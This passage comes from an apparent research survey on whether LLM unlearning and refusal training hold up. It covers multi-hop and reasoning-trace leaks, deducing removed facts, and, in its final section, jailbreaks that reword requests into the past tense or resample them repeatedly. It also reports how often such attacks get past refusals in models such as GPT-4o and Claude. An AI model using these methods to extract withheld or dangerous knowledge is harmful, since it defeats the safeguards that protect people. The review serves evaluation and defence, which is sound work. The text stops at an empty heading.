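They also studied questions that a model got wrong even though it could recall both facts. For each question, they copied the internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one for the model to process again. This fixed up to 66% of the failures, which is an upper limit because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. Still, the result suggests that later layers often lack the fact needed for the second step. Later layers therefore probably don't duplicate every fact stored in the middle layers, though they may duplicate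 some well-known ones.

Shah and colleagues' evidence shows that their explanation is possible, but not that it is right. They describe a single running example, about King, and they deliberately chose cases in which the direct question failed and the two-hop question leaked. They did not check whether the answer also appears late in two-hop questions that do not leak, which is the comparison needed to test the explanation. They call the explanation a candidate and leave a quantitative analysis to others.

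The layer ranges are also too broad to separate the two routes, because layers 12 to 32 of a 32-layer model include much of the middle. Biran and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the model Shah and colleagues used, and found that when it answered a two-hop question correctly, the answer first appeared at layer 13.5 on average. Unlearning aimed at the middle layers should disrupt that lookup too.

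The biggest problem with attributing this pattern to damage in particular layers is that it also occurs when no layer has changed. One of the 12 methods leaves the weights alone and tells the model in its prompt that it no longer knows about the person. The share of answers that survived was 15% at one hop, 20% at two and 34% at three, much like the average for the other methods. A simpler explanation is that the model follows the instruction when it detects that a question concerns the person, which it does less often when the question is roundabout. Methods that change the weights could fail for a similar reason if they train the model to react to certain names or titles.

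The model may instead have memorised a direct connection between Jack Torrance and Stephen King, which lets it answer without following the chain. Training against "Who wrote *The Shining*?" would leave that connection in place. Researchers could detect it with the check from Biran and colleagues, by asking an unlearned model for "the author of Jack Torrance" without mentioning a book.

What a developer should do next depends on the cause of the leak. If it comes from a direct connection, adding questions about Torrance and other characters to the forget set might stop it, though a famous author has many characters to cover. If the fact survives in later layers, adding more such questions may not help unless the training also changes those layers.

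## What leaks when an unlearned model reasons in writing?

Written reasoning can turn a question that describes a person into one that names them. Asked who is married to the writer nicknamed the King of Horror, a model may first write that the writer is Stephen King. It then only has to recall whom King married.

If the model has unlearned King, its reasoning trace (the text it writes before its answer) may identify King even if the answer reveals nothing. But writing the name can also work against the person asking, because it brings the model back to the direct question, whose answer unlearning usually suppresses.

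### Unlearning Elon Musk

Maharjan and Liu tested this with ShadowBench, in which a model has to match two traits of an unnamed person. They made Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B unlearn Elon Musk, using 300 questions and answers that named him. The original models score 100% because the test uses only questions they had solved by identifying the person. The leakage rate is the share of reasoning traces that name the target person.

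| Model and method | Correct about Musk | Correct about other people | Traces naming Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 58.4% | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 68.8% | 73.7% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 64.9% | 75.8% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 38.9% | 48.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 40.0% | 52.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 35.0% | 36.5% | 36.4% |

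Qwen still named Musk in about nine out of ten traces. For example, when a question described the founder of the Boring Company, Qwen wrote that this was Musk and that he had invested in SolarCity, then chose the SolarCity option.

Depending on the method, at least 21% to 35% of Qwen's traces named Musk but still ended in a wrong choice. Some of this is general damage to the model, because accuracy on people it was supposed to remember also fell, to about 75%. Accuracy on Musk was only 5 to 18 points lower. The percentages are consistent with a set of 77 questions about him, which is small enough that the differences between methods could easily be due to chance.

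Llama named Musk far less often, but it had also lost much of its other knowledge. It correctly answered at most 52% of the questions about other people, where guessing would give 25%.

The test's prompt raises the leakage rate by telling the model to work out which real person the question describes and giving a worked example that names Marie Curie. A high rate therefore shows that an unlearned model can identify Musk when told to, but not how often it would do so without that instruction. The leak is still a problem for developers, because any user can add such an instruction.

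### Had Qwen forgotten Musk when asked directly?

Maharjan and Liu call their result an "illusion of forgetting", in which the model retains knowledge that direct questions fail to elicit. The evidence that direct questions failed is mixed.

One measure is how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces. On direct questions about Musk, Qwen's score fell only from 0.31 to 0.27 with gradient ascent and to 0.28 with gradient difference. NPO cut it to 0.11, but the score for people the model was supposed to remember fell about as far, from 0.27 to 0.10. A milder NPO run produced the same drop while leaving the right answers about Musk almost as probable as before. The lower score probably reflects a change in how the model words its answers rather than a loss of facts.

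Perplexity, which rises as the model assigns the right answer a lower probability, is better evidence of forgetting. It rose from 2.5 to 70 with gradient difference, 128 with gradient ascent and 2,531 with NPO. Maharjan and Liu also kept only model versions that no longer produced Musk's name when asked directly. Direct recall had clearly become harder, but neither the perplexity scores nor this filter shows how many direct questions the models could still answer.

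### Famous and obscure people

In a wider test, Maharjan and Liu used NPO to make Qwen unlearn people from three fields.

| Field | Famous: correct | Famous: named in trace | Obscure: correct | Obscure: named in trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

Researchers conclude that an unlearned model leaks in two ways when it reasons in writing. If a question describes a famous person by one trait and asks for another, the model writes the name and uses it to find the answer. With obscure people, it links the two traits without naming anyone. The researchers consider the second kind of leak the greater privacy risk, because a filter that searches for the name would miss it.

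The first kind is well supported, though the actor result shows that a model can identify someone without reliably recalling facts about them. The model named the famous actor in about three-quarters of its traces but did not score far above chance.

The evidence for the second kind is much weaker. The figures for famous people in technology are identical to the Musk results, so each figure in the table probably covers one person. ShadowBench has on average only 8 to 11 questions about each obscure person, even before filtering, so 90% may mean nine right answers to just ten questions.

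Some of those answers may not be leaks. The unaltered Qwen scored 56.7% across all the obscure technology figures whether or not the question named the person, so it was probably matching the subject matter of the two traits, which requires no knowledge of the person. Testing a model that had never read about these people would show how much of the 60–90% comes from such matching.

It is also unclear why the names are missing. Maharjan and Liu suggest that the model has too little information about obscure people to reconstruct their names. But if they filtered these questions as they did for Musk, the original model produced the person's name every time, and the names would be missing because unlearning suppressed them.

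### Does the model need to write the name?

When Maharjan and Liu told Qwen3-8B not to write the name in its reasoning trace, its accuracy on 50 questions fell from 100% to 63%. They treat the drop as causal evidence that the model relies on the written name to find the answer, rather than just mentioning it in passing.

The fall probably overstates that reliance, because the questions were selected for success and the extra rule may have distracted the model. Rerunning the same questions without the rule would measure the effect of selection, and banning an unimportant word instead of the name would measure the distraction caused by having an extra rule. The 63% does not correspond to a whole number of answers out of 50, though it could be an average over several runs.

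If the result is taken at face value, the model still answered about half the questions correctly without writing the name, after allowing for lucky guesses. Training a model to keep names out of its traces would therefore not prevent every answer that depends on those names.

### When another model writes the steps

Someone trying to elicit a fact can also get the reasoning steps from a different model. Sinha, Baser and colleagues (2025), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning Attack*, tested models that had unlearned Harry Potter. They asked a second model, which still knew the books, to reason through a withheld fact such as where Harry went to school. They then turned each step into a separate question for the unlearned models.

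Some refusals revealed the answer. When asked to name the school, a model unlearned with a method called WHP replied that it had no information on a school called "Hogwarts". A model unlearned with Opt-Out, which mostly produces refusals, declined to describe Harry's first-year curriculum and then listed subjects he studied at Hogwarts.

The paper's summary reports that 62.5% of the questions recovered facts from a Llama model unlearned with WHP, but the detailed results give 34% for that model. The 62.5% figure is the rate for Opt-Out on direct questions. The overall rate for Opt-Out on Llama was 43%.

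It is also unclear which questions worked best. With Opt-Out on Llama, direct questions drew out leaks more often than indirect ones (62.5% against 20%), but with WHP they did so less often (27.5% against 40%). Sinha and colleagues sorted the questions partly by how the model responded, which makes these comparisons hard to interpret. They also report a 100% failure rate for RMU, but their example is a meaningless list of frogs, birds and other words, which shows damage to the model rather than a leak.

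Shah and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference when the unlearned models did it themselves. The two studies are compatible because a second model that retains the facts can generate useful questions and give the unlearned model many chances to reveal those facts.

Writing out the steps may also turn an indirect question into the direct question the model has learned to fail. A model that works out that Jack Torrance is the protagonist of *The Shining* still has to say who wrote *The Shining*. This would explain why the steps did not help, and it fits the many Qwen traces that named Musk but ended in a wrong answer. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

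### Scoring the trace separately from the answer

Several later studies test models trained to reason in writing, and score the reasoning trace and the answer separately. In *R-TOFU*, Yoon, Jeung and No (2025) added reasoning traces to Maini and colleagues' questions about fictional authors. They trained a reasoning model on the traces and answers, then had it unlearn some of the authors. Their forgetting scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means less of the original content remains.

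Training the model to answer "I don't know" while leaving its reasoning trace out of the training objective gave forgetting scores of 0.92 for answers and only 0.08 for traces. The model could still state the withheld facts in its trace before claiming not to know them. These scores are for the smallest forget set, which covers two authors.

For the same two authors, gradient ascent worked better when it targeted the traces instead of the answers, scoring 0.57 rather than 0.37 for answers and 0.46 rather than 0.18 for traces. With more authors to forget, targeting the traces still gave better results for traces but not for answers.

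These results come from a damaged model. In *CiPO*, Li, Chen and Ding (2026) found that the model Yoon and colleagues published scored zero on a set of school mathematics problems even before unlearning. Li and colleagues trained a less damaged version and saw a similar gap, with scores of 0.93 for answers and 0.25 for traces.

Another test used 260 questions about private details of public figures that two reasoning models could already answer. The goal was to make the models unlearn half of these facts. The table shows the effect of training the models to answer "I don't know" without training their reasoning traces. The trace score is an AI judge's rating of how much the trace reveals, where lower is better.

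| Model | Withheld facts: correct answers | Withheld facts: trace score | Facts to keep: correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, before | 80% | 0.79 | 79% |
| After | 5% | 0.64 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, before | 82% | 0.87 | 78% |
| After | 26% | 0.85 | 30% |

The second model's answers changed greatly, but its reasoning traces revealed almost as much as before. Both models also stopped answering most questions about the facts they should have kept, so training had taught them to answer "I don't know" in general rather than to forget particular facts.

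CiPO, the method that Li, Chen and Ding propose, trains a model on invented reasoning that leads to a false answer. They write in their summary that it completely removes the knowledge from traces and answers, but the trace scores were still 0.44 and 0.48. Replacing a fact with a false one also has a drawback. In *Reasoning-Aware Cross-Modal Association Unlearning in Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, a study of models that reason about images, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) count an unsupported substitute as a failure in its own right. The same substitute would count as a success under a leakage rate based only on whether the right name appears.

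### Clean traces and broken traces

Unlearning methods that disrupt a model's internal representations can leave less of the withheld knowledge in its reasoning trace than methods that only change its answers. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU, a method of the first kind, to two reasoning models and tested them on the WMDP questions about dangerous knowledge. An AI judge counted a trace as a leak if it added relevant knowledge, correctly ruled out an option or pointed to the right answer. RMU cut the share of leaking traces from 72% to 20% in one model and from 86% to 31% in the other.

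The paper's own method, R²MU, also scrambles the model's representation of its reasoning about the forget set. It reduced the leaks to 1% and 0% and largely preserved scores on mathematics and science tests. However, the judge counted irrelevant text as successful forgetting, so a nonsensical trace would pass.

When Maccoby and Wang (2026) applied R²MU to the fictional authors in *REDaCT*, the model's reasoning broke down into nonsense on 95% to 100% of questions about the forgotten authors. In their example, the model repeated fragments of text and never reached an answer. A model can still score well on mathematics if the damage is confined to the withheld topic. But if it breaks down whenever someone mentions a particular person, the breakdown also signals that information about that person is being withheld.

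Maccoby and Wang instead check each sentence of the trace and steer the model towards a refusal at the first leak. This leaves the weights unchanged, so it gives no protection if someone can run the model without the filter.

### Does a leaking trace prove that the fact is still in the weights?

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) argue in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* that a trace revealing more than the answer is not enough to show a hidden memory. They taught a reasoning model a distinctive phrase about each of 60 fictional authors, then applied NPO to the answers only. When they gave the model the first six tokens of a phrase, the full phrase appeared in 83% of its traces and 60% of its answers.

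They then replaced the trace with a short neutral sentence, without changing the weights. The full phrase now appeared in only 37% of answers, and in 20% when the trace was empty. In a second run with a different random seed, the same replacements instead raised the rate to between 98% and 100%. On another model, the measured gap reversed because the model often wrote its reasoning outside the usual markers, so the scoring program recorded an empty trace.

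The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of what a model remembers. Even so, the prompt contained only the first six tokens, so the rest of each phrase must have come from the weights. If a withheld fact appears in a trace, it has leaked to anyone who can read the trace, even if the answer omits it.

Testers should also score, in the same way, the traces of a model that never saw the withheld facts, because a model can guess some of them. *TOFU*'s fictional authors resemble one another, and *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) reports that a model trained without the forget set still gave some of the supposedly withheld answers. Traces are usually much longer than answers, so a model has more chances to mention the right fact by luck.

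Evaluators should also test the unlearned model with its reasoning switched off. Yoon and colleagues trained one model to write "I don't know" in both its trace and its answer. With reasoning on, the model appeared to have completely forgotten the authors it was meant to forget by the fourth round of training. When the researchers forced it to skip the trace, it again gave answers that closely matched the withheld ones.

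## Can a removed fact be deduced from what the model still knows?

Even when a fact has been completely removed from a model, it can sometimes be deduced from other facts that remain. Suppose unlearning erases Stephen King's marriage from the weights but leaves the fact that the novelist Joe Hill is the son of Stephen and Tabitha King. Anyone who gets the model to name Hill's parents can guess whom King married.

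A multi-hop question usually uses the withheld fact as a step towards another answer, so it mostly tests whether the model still stores that fact. In deduction, the withheld fact is the conclusion, and the model needs only the facts that lead to it. If the model has already lost a fact, such as a marriage, but can still deduce it, training harder against that fact would not help.

### A small family tree

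Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, introduced a stricter goal called deep unlearning, under which nobody should be able to deduce the removed fact from the facts that remain. Their example is an invented family. A developer removes the fact that Camila Flores is Wyatt Ross's parent, but the model still knows two others:

- Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross.
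- Camila's husband is Xavier Ross.

One of their rules is that if a woman's husband is someone's father, that person is her child. The two remaining facts therefore imply the deleted one. The rule fails for stepchildren, so in a real family the conclusion would be likely but not certain.

Deleting either fact about Xavier blocks this deduction, but there may be others. Suppose the model also knows that Camila has a daughter, Ada, and that Ada is Wyatt's sister. Another rule is that siblings have the same parents, so the model can still deduce that Camila is Wyatt's parent. The developer now has to delete three facts: the target, one of the two about Xavier, and one of the two about Ada.

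In formal terms, let K be the facts the model knows and R the rules. The deductive closure Ω(K, R) contains everything in K and everything that follows from it by applying the rules repeatedly. A method that removes the set of facts U has deeply unlearned the target k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

A deep unlearning set is minimal, written U\*, if putting any of its facts back would make the target deducible again. There are often several such sets. The Xavier and Ada example has four, and Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 for more than half of the facts in their own data.

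They score each method on recall and accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the highest figure. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept. A method can have high recall without blocking the deduction. If it deletes only Camila's parenthood, its recall is one third. If it also deletes the fact about Wyatt's father, recall rises to two thirds, but the target still follows from the facts about Ada.

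### Unlearning one fact at a time

The test data covers 100 invented people, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts and 48 rules. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned four models on it, the largest being Llama 3 8B, and had them unlearn 55 family facts one at a time. Deeply unlearning one of these facts can require removing more than ten others.

None of the four methods reached 80% on both recall and accuracy. The best accuracy at 80% recall was 77%, for gradient ascent on Llama 2 7B, so the model lost almost a quarter of its other facts when one was removed. Most of the lost facts were closely related to the removed one. At 80% recall, gradient ascent on the two Llama models kept over 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

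These results are not very surprising, because the methods trained only against the target fact and did not specify which supporting facts to remove. Recall could rise only when the training happened to remove the right ones as well. The experiment shows that ordinary unlearning does not achieve deep unlearning by accident, but it does not test methods that target the supporting facts.

### Mapping real knowledge

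Fixed rules work well for family relationships, but most real facts support each other more loosely. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) used an AI judge instead of rules and real entities instead of invented people. They took their facts from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million triples built mainly from Wikipedia and Wikidata, and chose 200 facts that each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, already knew.

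To find out what an unlearned model still knew around a withheld fact, they built a map:

1. They started from the fact's subject and took every entity within three steps of it in YAGO as a candidate.
2. They asked the model whether each possible triple was true, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Unknown".
3. They kept a triple if the model chose "Yes" and was confident enough. The cut-off was an entropy of 1, which is the uncertainty of a model split evenly between "Yes" and one other option.
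4. They repeated the process from each newly added entity, up to a path of three links.

OpenAI's o4-mini then read the map and rated from 0 to 5 how well the withheld fact could be inferred from it, with instructions to ignore its own knowledge. The unlearning score is the average of

(rating before unlearning − rating after) / rating before

so 1 means that nothing pointing to the fact remains. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated the score from the model's confidence in the withheld fact alone. On 50 test cases, the judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The students sometimes missed routes in maps with 50 to 100 facts, and the judge sometimes missed inferences with several steps.

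In most of the 40 combinations of model, method and training format, including the related facts lowered the score by at least 20%, and in more than half it lowered the score by over 30%. These percentages exaggerate the problem because the score for the withheld fact alone was below 0.2 in 23 of the 40 combinations, so small drops become large percentages. For example, a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%.

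The informative cases are the 12 where the score for the fact alone was above 0.6. The related facts lowered that score by 2% to 31%. The unlearning method NegGrad+ works like gradient difference, and SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere. Here are four of the 12 cases.

| Model and method | Score for the fact alone | Score with related facts | Answers about nearby facts unchanged |
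|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 0.69 | 0.59 | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, SCRUB | 0.96 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, NegGrad+ | 0.70 | 0.53 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SCRUB | 0.96 | 0.94 | 61% |

Only two of the 12, NPO on Llama and NegGrad+ on Qwen, left more than 80% of the answers about nearby facts unchanged. The others blocked inference at least partly by damaging the model's knowledge of nearby facts.

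Some of the judge's inferences are also weak. One withheld fact was that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. After unlearning, the model no longer gave this fact with confidence, but it retained the facts that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns the building. The judge counted the withheld fact as inferable, which is a reasonable guess, but an architect can work for a company without designing every building it owns.

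Both studies measured whether the premises survive, which matters if a person collects the model's answers and does the reasoning. Neither asked the unlearned model to draw the conclusion itself. A model that has to answer immediately may well fail to combine the same facts, as Balesni and colleagues found with invented facts, though it should do better if it can reason in writing.

### How many supporting facts should a developer remove?

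Wei and colleagues give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. The lost fact is easy to deduce from the other two, so a developer has to remove one of those as well to block the inference. Removing the fact about the summit crater deletes a harmless detail about Mount Fuji, and removing the fact about how craters form affects the model's knowledge of every other volcano.

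Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested a compromise. They first searched the original model for ways to deduce the withheld fact. For example, Ron and Ginny Weasley can be identified as siblings because Arthur Weasley is the father of both, or because Molly is their mother. They then calculated a minimum cut, the set of facts with the lowest total weight whose removal blocks every deduction they found. Each fact's weight is the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to remove facts in which the model has less confidence.

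They used 100 facts from the Harry Potter books, choosing the ones with the most supporting routes. The table gives their results for gradient ascent. The first score for each model ranges from 0 (every route is intact) to 1 (every route is broken).

| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5-27B: routes broken | Qwen: nearby answers unchanged | Gemma 4 31B: routes broken | Gemma: nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
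| Targets only | 0.80 | 89% | 0.55 | 89% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 0.96 | 71% | 1.00 | 0% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.93 | 75% | 0.69 | 91% |

The cut clearly helped on Gemma, where removing every supporting fact ruined the model's answers about the rest of the books. It helped only a little on Qwen, where unlearning the targets alone had already broken most of the routes for deducing them, perhaps because all 100 facts concern the same few families and one target often supports another.

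Gemma probably did not lose all those facts, despite the 0%. Its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge, hardly changed, while its score on a set of reasoning tasks also fell to zero. A model that had stopped giving usable answers would produce the same pattern. If that happened here, Gemma's perfect score for broken routes is weak evidence of forgetting.

A cut can break only the routes that the search finds. On Gemma, the search found 1,376 valid routes, while a map that the researchers built from the books contained 2,794. The cut also became less effective with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Fewer routes probably lead to a fact about a private person, so the dilemma should be less severe for the people most likely to ask for deletion.

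Whether a benchmark detects this kind of over-forgetting depends on which retained facts it checks. Dahal and colleagues draw their retained facts from types of relation unrelated to the withheld one. This measures general damage cleanly but would miss most of the harm to supporting facts.

### Connecting the Dots

A model may also deduce a fact left out of its training data if the remaining documents imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn a fact that no single training document contained. They gave five cities, including Paris, code names such as "City 50337", and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city. Each statement gave that city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away.

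When asked which city a code name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, without written reasoning or any of the distances in the prompt. They could also use what they had learned. When asked to pick a typical food of the unnamed city over dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57%.

The other four tasks had mixed results, shown here for GPT-3.5.

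| Task | Training text | What the models learned |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions from an unnamed city | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | Gave the right hidden values a probability of 80%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a hidden function | Defined most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
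| Coins | Single flips of a biased coin | Were poor at stating the bias, though their probabilities separated 70% heads from 80% in 22 of 24 models |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two unlabelled functions | Were poor at identifying the pair, but better than the baseline |

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues describe the ability as unreliable and sensitive to the wording of the prompt. They thought models of the time were unlikely to show it in situations that matter for safety, which would require much more complex inferences.

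Later studies reproduced the effect only in part. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B. Fine-tuning with small added weights in every layer barely worked. The model did well on a function and moderately well on a city, Tokyo, when they restricted the added weights to one layer or instead added a single learned vector to its internal state wherever the code name appeared. They suggest that fine-tuning steers the model towards a concept it already represents.

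If that is right, the experiment is closer to seeing through a pseudonym than to reconstructing a lost fact. GPT-3.5 already knew about Paris and its distance from other cities, and only had to learn that the code name meant Paris. A developer who replaces "Stephen King" with a code throughout the training data should therefore expect the model to work out whom the code refers to, if it has also read about him under his own name. The result is much weaker evidence about whether a model could reconstruct a dangerous laboratory method after a developer had filtered out every description of it.

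In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) ran a related test with three invented chatbots. They trained GPT-4o on descriptions of how each chatbot behaves, without any sample replies, then showed it sample replies and asked for the chatbot's name. It could often name Pangolin, which always answers in German. It mostly failed to name the other two, one that gives wrong yes-or-no answers and one that prefers words beginning with vowels. The smaller GPT-4o mini did poorly on all three.

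All these models are now old. Newer ones are much better at chaining facts without writing out the steps, so they may also be better at this kind of inference, but none of these studies tested that.

### Models that never saw the answer

A model can also produce a withheld fact by guessing. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* gives leakage rates for Llama 3.1 8B on 400 questions about the fictional authors created by Maini and colleagues. GPT-4o judged whether each answer revealed the withheld information. The indirect questions left out the author's name.

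| Model | Leaked to direct questions | Leaked to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on every author | 98.3% | 15.6% |
| Never trained on the withheld authors | 23.8% | 3.6% |
| Unlearned with NPO | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| Unlearned with RMU | 4.0% | 14.6% |

The judge found leaks in almost a quarter of the second model's answers to direct questions, even though that model had nothing to leak. For example, one question asks what inspiration Elvin Mammadov drew from his home city, Baku. The withheld answer mentions the city's rich culture, history and bustling life. The second model had not been trained on text about him, but its answer mentioned the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which most people could have written from the question alone.

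A leakage rate of zero is therefore the wrong target for this benchmark. NPO and RMU both scored below the baseline model that had none of the facts, which suggests that they suppressed ordinary guesses along with the facts. The baseline also makes RMU's failure on indirect questions clearer. RMU's leakage rate was 14.6%, compared with 3.6% from guessing alone and 15.6% for the fully trained model. By Skow and colleagues' formula for access left after unlearning, the RMU model kept about 91% of what indirect questions could elicit.

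### Is a deduction a leak?

The argument for counting deductions as leaks is that if someone can use a model to find out whom King married, it makes little difference to King whether the model recalled the marriage or supplied the facts that imply it. Wei and colleagues' definition takes this into account, counting a fact as unlearned only if a capable adversary cannot infer it from the model's answers. A model also makes such inferences easier because it brings together facts from documents that few people would have read together.

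On the other hand, a model retrained without the withheld fact would support the same deduction, so by the field's usual standard there is nothing left to remove. The supporting facts are often harmless and may concern someone else. Joe Hill's parentage, for example, is a fact about him, and he has not asked anyone to delete it. It is also not obvious where removal should stop, since general knowledge about volcanoes helps identify Mount Fuji. Qian and colleagues distinguish deep unlearning from a less demanding goal, faithful unlearning, in which the model loses the fact and closely connected versions of it but keeps unrelated knowledge.

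Which view is more convincing depends on why the developer is withholding the fact. For copyright, deducing a plot point from other facts is not a problem. With dangerous knowledge, the conclusion itself is harmful, so a model that can derive a weapon design from ordinary chemistry is still unsafe. Privacy falls in between. A near-certain inference about someone's health seems as bad as a remembered diagnosis, but a guess that a writer from Baku admires its culture is harmless.

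Whether deductions count as leaks also affects which baseline a tester needs. Subtracting the score of a model trained without the withheld fact removes lucky guesses, but it also removes deductions, because that model still has the supporting facts. To count deductions as leaks while excluding guesses, a tester would need a model trained on neither the fact nor anything that implies it.

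## Do refusals hold when a request is reworded?

Refusal training leaves the answers in the model's weights, and developers can train on only some of the ways to word a request. Protection therefore depends on whether the model also refuses wordings that weren't in its training. Most research on this concerns harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud, rather than requests for facts about a named person.

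### The past-tense study

The best-known test is now two years old. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) took 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. They tried up to 20 rewordings per request and counted a success if at least one reply was unsafe. They then repeated the test with questions about the future. These are the success rates with GPT-4 as the judge:

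| Model | Direct request | Past tense, up to 20 tries | Future tense, up to 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |

Rewording requests in the future tense worked less well than rewording them in the past tense on every model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training may include more requests about future or hypothetical events, or that models treat questions about history as more innocent. They did not test either explanation.

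The measured size of the effect depends on the judge. With Llama 3 70B judging, the success rate of past-tense requests to GPT-4o was 65% instead of 88%. The o1 models, which reason before answering, often gave generic information of little use to an attacker, even when the judges counted the reply as unsafe.

Adding past-tense examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's training data removed most of the difference between its refusal rates for the original and past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned it on a mix of ordinary conversations and refusals of past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, then tested it on the other 50.

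| Refusals as a share of the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The model could learn to recognise past-tense requests, but it also began to refuse harmless requests on the same topics. More varied training data might reduce these unnecessary refusals.

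### How much comes from asking again?

The rise from 1% to 88% reflects both the new wording and the extra tries. A single past-tense rewording succeeded on 57% of requests to GPT-4o, so most of the rise came from the wording. The other 31 points came from further tries, each with another new wording, so they could be due to the wording, the repetition, or both.

Repetition can achieve a lot even when the wording stays the same. If a model complies with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

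1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent tries will succeed about 18% of the time. But GPT-4o's 1% was one success in 100 requests, so its true rate could have been as high as 5%. At that rate, 20 direct tries might have succeeded on up to 64% of requests. The comparison needed a control that repeated each direct request 20 times.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how often researchers omit this control. In one published comparison, one attack method had 392 attempts per request and the other had one. They also sent Llama 2 7B 160 unchanged requests 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output very random, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study reached 88% on the same requests, though with a different judge. Many of the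 160 requests were not really harmful, so both figures look worse than they are.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in a more ordinary setting for *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without rewording them. The model complied with none on the first try. After 100 tries each, the success rate was 100% if any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 50% if an AI judge also had to find the answer specific and convincing. One of the researchers read the replies informally and put the rate at about 42%.

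Counting every reply without a refusal as a success can greatly overstate the success rate. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into rarely spoken languages, the success rate across three models was 96% by that measure and 2.7% with a stricter judge. In 31 of the 50 replies they reviewed from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

Safety training may make unsafe answers unlikely but not impossible. Repeatedly sampling a model's answers does not directly show what knowledge remains in its weights.

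### How do newer models fare?

The evidence on models from 2025 and 2026 is thin. In *Retroactive Chain-of-Thought (RetroCoT)*, Hajizadeh (2026) repeated the past-tense test on GPT-4o with one try per request and found a success rate of 20%, compared with 0% for direct requests. The 20% rate is well below the 57% from 2024, but Hajizadeh used 50 different requests and required two judges to agree, so the lower rate does not prove that OpenAI had improved the model.

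A more elaborate reframing succeeded on 58% of requests to GPT-4o and on none to GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.4-mini. The two newer models mentioned the reframing when they refused, which suggests that their training had covered it. But they complied with about half of the requests when Hajizadeh reworded the requests in another way. That wording gave the models some initial help, so the figure is probably too high. Hajizadeh did not test plain past-tense requests on the GPT-5 models, so it is unknown whether OpenAI has fixed that weakness.

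*ADVERSA* (2026) tested larger models in conversations where another AI model played the attacker. Refusals failed in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, and in one of five each with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Three of these four failures came in the first round, so they depended on how the attacker presented the request rather than on persistence. The sample is far too small to rank the models, since one failure in five is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 72%. The attacker model also sometimes refused to take part.

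### Refusal triggers

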